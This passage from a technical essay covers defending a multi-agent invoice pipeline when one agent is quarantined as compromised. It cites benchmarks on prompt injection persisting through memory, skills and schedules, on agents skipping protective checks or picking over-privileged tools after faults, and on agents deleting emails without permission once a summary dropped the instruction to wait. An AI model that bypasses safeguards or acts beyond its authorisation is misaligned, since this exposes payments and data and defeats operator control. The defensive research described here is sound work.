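These defences only help before a replacement inherits reader 3's files. This agrees with the earlier finding that attaching a warning to a suspicious value hardly reduced wrong answers, while withholding the value did. Automatic scanning isn't a substitute either. When the team repeated the memory tests in Hermes, its built-in scanner for malicious memory entries matched none of the 89 files it should have caught. Harm was less common there, at 3–28% depending on the model, because the models refused more often.

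### Passing on only checked facts

The short list of facts suggested earlier for a handover blocks more routes of infection than a warning does. If the list has only fixed fields and the company leaves out free text, such as comments and payment references, there is no place in it for a planted instruction.

A false fact can still fit the required format, and false facts did the most harm in the tests by Li and colleagues. In one test, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent chose the right tool but deleted the product whose ID the attacker had supplied. That ID would have passed a format check.

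So each field needs a check against a source that reader 3 couldn't change. If reader 3 had permission to update the supplier file, the account in that file is suspect too, and the company has to check an older copy or call the supplier. These checks are manageable for a reader because the orchestrator knows most of the facts before any agent opens the invoice. An agent that has spent a day investigating a dispute holds conclusions that no database can confirm, so the company would have to repeat the work or have a person review them. A short list can also leave out a rule the old agent was following.

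### Read-only memory for a trial period

The replacement will also read untrusted invoices, so it can pick up the infection directly from them. If its memory is read-only for the first few days, planted text can't outlast the session in which it arrives. Xu and colleagues recommend such controls outside the model, including a quarantine for anything an agent tries to write to memory, but they didn't test one.

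The closest evidence comes from a defence that Li and colleagues tested on four models. A separate model monitored incoming tool results and checked each proposed change to memory or skills, blocking those it classified as unsafe. This reduced the share of cases with harm from 31.8% to 16.4%. Written rules in the prompt reduced it to 21.4%, and a monitor that only marked unsafe tool results reduced it to 19.8%. Blocking every write should protect memory and skills better, since it does not depend on the monitor's accuracy, but an infection could still spread through the conversation history. The company would therefore also have to start a new session often, ideally for each invoice.

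Making the replacement agent's memory read-only during the trial period helps only if the memory starts clean. If it already contains an infected note, the note stays there throughout the trial. The schedule and configuration files also have to be read-only, or planted text can be saved there instead.

A reader agent loses little more than some notes on new layouts in such a trial. Other agents may lose more, such as one that has to remember for several days which suppliers have answered a query. The software could save these agents' proposed notes in a separate file for a person or a simple program to approve each evening.

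Wactorz has another kind of trial, for the trained models that its agents use. A new version runs beside the old one on the same inputs, and nobody acts on its results until it has done well enough. The invoice company could give the new reader copies of invoices that the other readers are handling and compare the account numbers. The stage stays one reader short during the trial, which is acceptable for an afternoon. The company should include some large invoices, because a trial on ordinary ones would miss an instruction that applies only to large ones.

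### Does a different model help?

Changing the model may help because text that fools one model may not fool another. In CarryoverBench, a planted email led GLM-5 to add a recurring task that later sent a colleague the attacker's link. Given the same email, GPT-5.4 described the request to the user and left the schedule unchanged.

GPT-5.4 saved a planted scheduled task in 1 of 30 cases, and Qwen did so in 28. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5.4 would have prevented almost all of these infections, while replacing GPT-5.4 with Qwen would have caused many more. Switching to a different model therefore helps only if the new model is more resistant.

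A model's resistance also depends on the route. In tests by Li and colleagues, instructions planted in the conversation history did harm in 74% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and 9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions were planted in skills, they did harm in 57% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and 93% with Gemini. A company that changes the model but copies the skills could therefore end up worse off.

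Neither study reports which cases misled both models in a pair, so it is unclear whether models fail independently, meaning that a failure by one makes a failure by the other no more likely. But the totals limit the possible overlap. False facts in the history misled GPT-5.4 in 77 of 150 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 142. At least 69 cases must have misled both, since 77 and 142 add up to 69 more than 150. So if Gemini had replaced GPT-5.4, it would have avoided the harm in at most 8 of the 77 cases. If GPT-5.4 had replaced Gemini, it would have avoided the harm in at least 65 of the 142.

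These limits don't show whether the two models fail independently, because independent failures would produce about 73 shared cases, well within the possible range of 69 to 77. They do show that independence helps little when both models fail often. False facts in the history misled each of the seven models in at least 44% of cases. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across twelve models and three agent frameworks, that agents often fail to recognise attacks through saved state and compromised skills. This suggests that many models share a weakness.

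In both benchmarks, the same model saved the planted text and later acted on it, so the results don't show how a replacement of a different make would behave in a quarantine. It would inherit notes that it might never have saved itself, and it might recognise them as odd or trust them because they appear to be its own. OpenAI's agents of 19 July did use what earlier agents running a different model had left, but both models came from the same company, and one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

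Replacing reader 3 with a different model helps mainly against the next invoice with the same planted text, and the company should first make sure that the replacement inherits nothing from reader 3. The company can measure how much protection the second model adds by running both models on the same few hundred test invoices, some with planted text, and counting how many fool both. The test should include false account numbers as well as instructions, and both models should start with the notes and skills they would have in production.

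## When the workaround skips a safety check

Another reader can take over reader 3's work. If the checker is the suspect agent, however, the orchestrator can keep payments going by sending the readers' records straight to the payment agent. The company then still pays 32 invoices a minute, but a false account number goes to the bank unchecked.

People make the same choice under pressure. Cloudflare filters malicious traffic for websites. When it had an outage in November 2025, some customers routed visitors around it to stay online. Krebs on Security reported that this may have exposed their sites to attacks Cloudflare normally blocks.

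### Tasks that finish without their protection

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents skip safety checks to work around faults without being told to. Seven models performed twelve tasks involving files, uploads and database queries. Each task had a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a report before uploading it, or checking access before running a query. The researchers split the 756 runs evenly among no faults, random faults and faults aimed at the protective step.

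| Faults | Runs that ended normally | Protection lost after a fault | All runs without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | – | 33.5% |
| Random | 247 | 9 (3.6%) | 37.2% |
| Targeted | 249 | 41 (16.5%) | 49.4% |

Random faults hit the protective step less often, which explains part of the gap between the last two rows. The first row is perhaps more worrying, since a third of the runs had no protection even though nothing had failed. If we exclude the losses that followed a fault, 82 to 84 runs in each row lacked protection. The faults therefore seem to add to the agents' existing habit of skipping checks.

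Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task. An uploaded report looks the same whether or not anyone scanned it, so a measure of completed tasks counts these runs as successes. In the invoice pipeline, a dashboard of payments per minute would look normal, or even slightly better, with the checker missing. The company also needs to count how many payments were validly checked.

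DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault, but only because it often skipped the protective step from the start, as it did in 25 of 36 targeted runs. With Qwen Plus, targeted faults raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points.

Telling the agents clearly about the failure didn't help much. In a follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs, agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs when the tool reported an explicit failure, 31% when it reported an incomplete result and 34% when the result was unknown. An explicit refusal may stop an agent from inventing a number, as earlier experiments found, but it doesn't reliably stop the agent from going ahead without a check. In 68 runs, agents continued even after a verification tool confirmed that the protection was missing.

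Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro more likely to drop the protection. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the step could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such rise. An agent that keeps calling a quarantined checker may be refused far more than three times.

Ma and colleagues made tools fail rather than whole agents. When a scanner fails, the agent that called it decides what to do next, but if the checker is quarantined, the orchestrator or the payment agent decides. Nobody has measured how often either would bypass the checker. An orchestrator that is an ordinary program takes only the routes its developers wrote. The danger of a bypass is greater if a language model does the routing, or if an engineer hurriedly writes a new route during the incident.

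*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that failures push agents towards riskier tools. The study gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three that had more power than the task needed. Any of the six could do the job, but the ordinary ones had temporary faults. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In tasks where the powerful tools skipped a safety step, agents used one too early in anywhere from 0.9% of cases (Claude 4.6 Sonnet) to 87.1% (Qwen3-8B).

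Labelling the tools is a partial remedy. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the 544 tasks with each tool's power shown in its description. This cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to half, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to those tools until the ordinary ones had failed. So instead of relying on labels, the invoice company should make sure no agent has a tool that can pay without a check, even when the checker is missing.

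### How ARGUS keeps the protection in place

Ma and colleagues propose ARGUS, a three-part system that lets an agent change its route but not the conditions for the final action.

The first keeps a list of obligations, separate from the agent's plan. The operator writes the rules in advance, for example that an upload needs a scan and an authorisation. If $P$ is the set of rules, $a$ the action the agent wants to take, $s$ the current state and $E$ the evidence so far, the outstanding obligations are

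$$U = \{\,o \in O(P,a,s) : o \text{ has no valid evidence in } E\,\}$$

where $O(P,a,s)$ is everything the rules require for that action. The action can go ahead only when $U$ is empty. A failed tool leaves its obligation on the list, and a call to a tool doesn't count as evidence unless the call succeeded. Evidence also applies only to the exact thing the tool examined, so if a file changes after its scan, it needs a new one. For an invoice, a check of one account number wouldn't cover a different number entered later.

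The second part tests a proposed recovery plan in isolation. For file tasks, it runs each step on copies and checks for unmet obligations as it goes. This catches steps in the wrong order. For example, a plan that changes a file before copying it doesn't preserve the original, even though it has the same two steps as the correct plan and also produces a backup file.

The third part checks again just before the upload, query or payment, because a file may have changed or someone may have withdrawn permission since the plan passed its trial. It covers every registered tool that can perform that action, so an agent can't avoid the check by switching tools.

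The team tested ARGUS with four models in 864 runs, half of which had faults in the protective step. There were 97 violations without enforcement and none in the 576 scheduled runs with it. A gate that every action must pass should prevent violations by design, so the result mainly confirms that the gate worked on these tasks. Like Khan's gate, this one doesn't cover tools that bypass it.

The more informative result is how much legitimate work survived. One version of ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and the other also told the agent what was missing and how to obtain it. With faults, the results by model were:

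- GPT-4o mini completed 26% of tasks with blocking alone and 64% with recovery help. The comparison of matched tasks was too imprecise to rule out chance.
- DeepSeek Flash went from 78% to 100%.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly everything with blocking alone. Without enforcement it had completed all 36 tasks, but only 19 of them with protection.
- Qwen Plus gained less from the recovery help. Without enforcement it had completed 30 of 36 tasks, only 7 of them with protection.

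Most of the benefit seems to come from the guidance. Agents had only 23 recovery plans accepted in the whole experiment and carried out 21, too few to explain the gains. The invoice company could therefore build the list of obligations and the final check without the more complicated trial environment.

Ma and colleagues also added payments to ARGUS, using a local test ledger and scripted steps instead of a language model. Changing a payment's fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. They then withdrew or changed the permissions behind actions after their approval. The basic version of ARGUS let all 112 actions through, while a version that looked up the current permission each time rejected them all.

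ARGUS assumes that its evidence is trustworthy, so approvals that a suspect checker issued before the quarantine would still count as valid. The company should therefore tie each approval to the checker's authority and withdraw that authority when the quarantine begins, so that the final check rejects any unpaid invoice that the checker approved.

### Which roles can the pipeline do without?

A fallback path keeps work moving, but whether it is safe depends on what the quarantined agent protected. The company can decide this in advance for each role by asking which checks would be missing when the money leaves the account.

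| Suspect agent | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | Bypass it and add the entries later | It works after the payment, and the bank's records contain what it needs |
| Reader | Use an equivalent substitute | Later agents need its record, and another reader can make one from the invoice |
| Checker | Use an equivalent substitute, or stop payments if there is none | No later agent would catch a false account number |
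| Payment agent | Stop payments until someone has traced the unfinished ones | The bank may already have paid, and the money is hard to recover |
| Orchestrator | Stop the whole pipeline | It routes every message, so it could send work around any check |

The ledger agent is safe to bypass only if no other agent uses the ledger to decide whether an invoice still needs paying. If one does, missing entries can lead to double payments, so the ledger agent needs a substitute.

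An equivalent substitute has to establish the same facts as the original, but it can use a different method. A simple program could replace the checker by comparing the account number and amount with the supplier file and the purchase order. It would need copies of both records that the suspect checker couldn't have changed. If the checker also confirms that the goods arrived, the program has to do that too.

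People alone couldn't replace the checker, since one hour's invoices take 64 hours to check by hand. If the program cleared 95% of them, four people could check the remaining 96 an hour. Invoices that neither the program nor a person has cleared should wait.

While the checker or the payment agent is in quarantine, payments stop, but the readers can keep working and their records can wait in a queue.

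The rule also removes a reason to attack the checker. In the study's threat model, the attacker only makes the protective service fail, for example by using up a request quota that the service shares with other programs, and gives the agent no instructions. An attacker could similarly send an invoice designed to trip the checker's alarm. The attacker's other invoices would then get paid if the pipeline skipped the check, but would only be delayed if it held payments until the check could run.

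### How a requirement turns into a suggestion

A substitute checker also has to know which conditions are already in force. Suppose the original checker put an invoice on hold until the supplier confirmed its new bank account by phone. If the handover includes only "new account, confirmation outstanding", the substitute may assume the call can wait until after payment.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In each task, a reviewing model correctly identified a condition that had to stop an action, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handover, and an executor chose an action from it without seeing the full policy. The table gives percentages for some of the handovers.

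| How the handover treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Left the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed format | 27.8 | 0.0 |

Many handovers still mentioned the condition. One described a missing approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up a deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

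Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 damaged handovers to two executors, which chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four things: the instruction to stop, the unmet requirement, who could approve the action, and what to do in the meantime. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%. In a related test, restoring only the requirement barely helped, and the rate was still 73.4%. Restoring the instruction to stop was enough to prevent all forbidden actions.

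Telling the executor to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it left the handover as damaged as before. If the executor passes the handover on, the next agent receives the same damaged version. An operator who looked only at the final action would not notice the damage.

The forbidden-action rates partly reflect the test's design, because the executor had instructions to treat a mere caveat as non-binding. The rates also varied widely, from 0% with GPT-5.4-mini to 58% with one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The finding that handovers weaken conditions is more robust, since it appeared with every model configuration.

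### A clean handover can lose the rules

A short list of checked facts helps keep an infection out of the handover, but short handovers tend to preserve facts and lose conditions. Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured this in *Facts Without Rules* (2026), using notes that limited who could see a piece of information. They scored how much survived from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything intact). When GPT-5-mini had to write a handover in 25 words, the score for the limits fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while the score for the facts stayed above 0.99.

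Vague wording offered little protection even when it survived the handover. GPT-5-mini revealed the protected information in 35 of 48 cases when the handover said "use discretion", compared with 2 of 48 when it explicitly called the information confidential. A fixed field listing who could see each fact reduced the leaks to zero, but deliberately reversing the field's contents brought them back in 44 of 48 cases. A fixed format keeps out free text, but a wrong value in it does as much harm as a missing rule.

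Automatic summaries have the same weakness. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. When the agent had the full conversation, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After software replaced the conversation with a summary, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Across the main tests, summaries kept 17% of conditions like this.

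The team's remedy suits a quarantine well. A small model reads only the user's messages and records any conditions in a separate list, which software adds to every summary. The list retained over 90% of the conditions. Because the small model never reads tool results or the agent's own writing, text planted in an invoice cannot get into the list directly.

A handover can exclude everything the suspect agent wrote and still give the replacement most of the conditions it must follow, because those come from the company's policy or a person's instructions. The orchestrator should store them before any agent starts work.

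A digital signature can protect a list of requirements as it passes between agents. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model extract each requirement from a request. Ordinary software then signed the list and checked the final decision against it. When an attacker altered the list in transit, the small model Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list and in none with a signed one. However, the signed system refused to act in almost all of the attacked runs.

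Signing the list didn't protect against an attacker who planted one line in the request before the software signed the list. That line raised violations with signed lists from 14.6% to 37.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% on another small model, Gemma 4 12B. Every violation under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. In the invoice pipeline, therefore, no agent that has read an invoice should write the list.

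Checking actions against the original request also works better than checking them against rules that agents pass down a chain. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. One task was to prepare a batch of supplier payments without issuing any. Checking each action against the user's request reduced unauthorised actions with every model configuration but lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points. The other method, in which agents passed down permissions that could only get narrower, blocked so much necessary work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points.

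### What every handover should carry

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends replacing free text between agents with fixed fields, and counts this among the most useful technical measures. For work that a suspect agent leaves behind, the fields should include at least:

- Invoice ID: this lets the replacement open the original invoice and the original instructions.
- Status: "do not pay", chosen from a fixed set of values, with the forbidden action named.
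- Requirement: what has to happen first, such as a phone call to the supplier on the number already on file.
- Authority: the role that can lift the hold, such as the finance manager.
- Meanwhile: what the replacement should do until then, such as hold the invoice and work on others.
- Limits on use: who may see the information.
- Source: the policy or instruction that each condition comes from.

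Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the company's own records and sign them. The payment system should then enforce the status itself, because a replacement agent can read a condition correctly and still ignore it. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, but did not eliminate them.

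Some conditions exist only because the suspect agent set them. The checker may have put an invoice on hold because it found a real problem, and no policy document records that. The company can discard the suspect agent's approvals but keep its holds until someone has reviewed them, since a wrong hold delays a payment, while a wrong approval can lose the money.

An infected checker could exploit this by putting every invoice on hold. The company should therefore have the substitute recheck the held invoices from the originals, and copy over only the hold and the invoice ID, not the checker's written reasons. If the substitute finds nothing wrong, a person can release the hold. At two minutes each, reviewing 30 holds takes an hour. If the checker has held all 1,920 invoices from the past hour, that is evidence of a fault, and the company can review a sample first.
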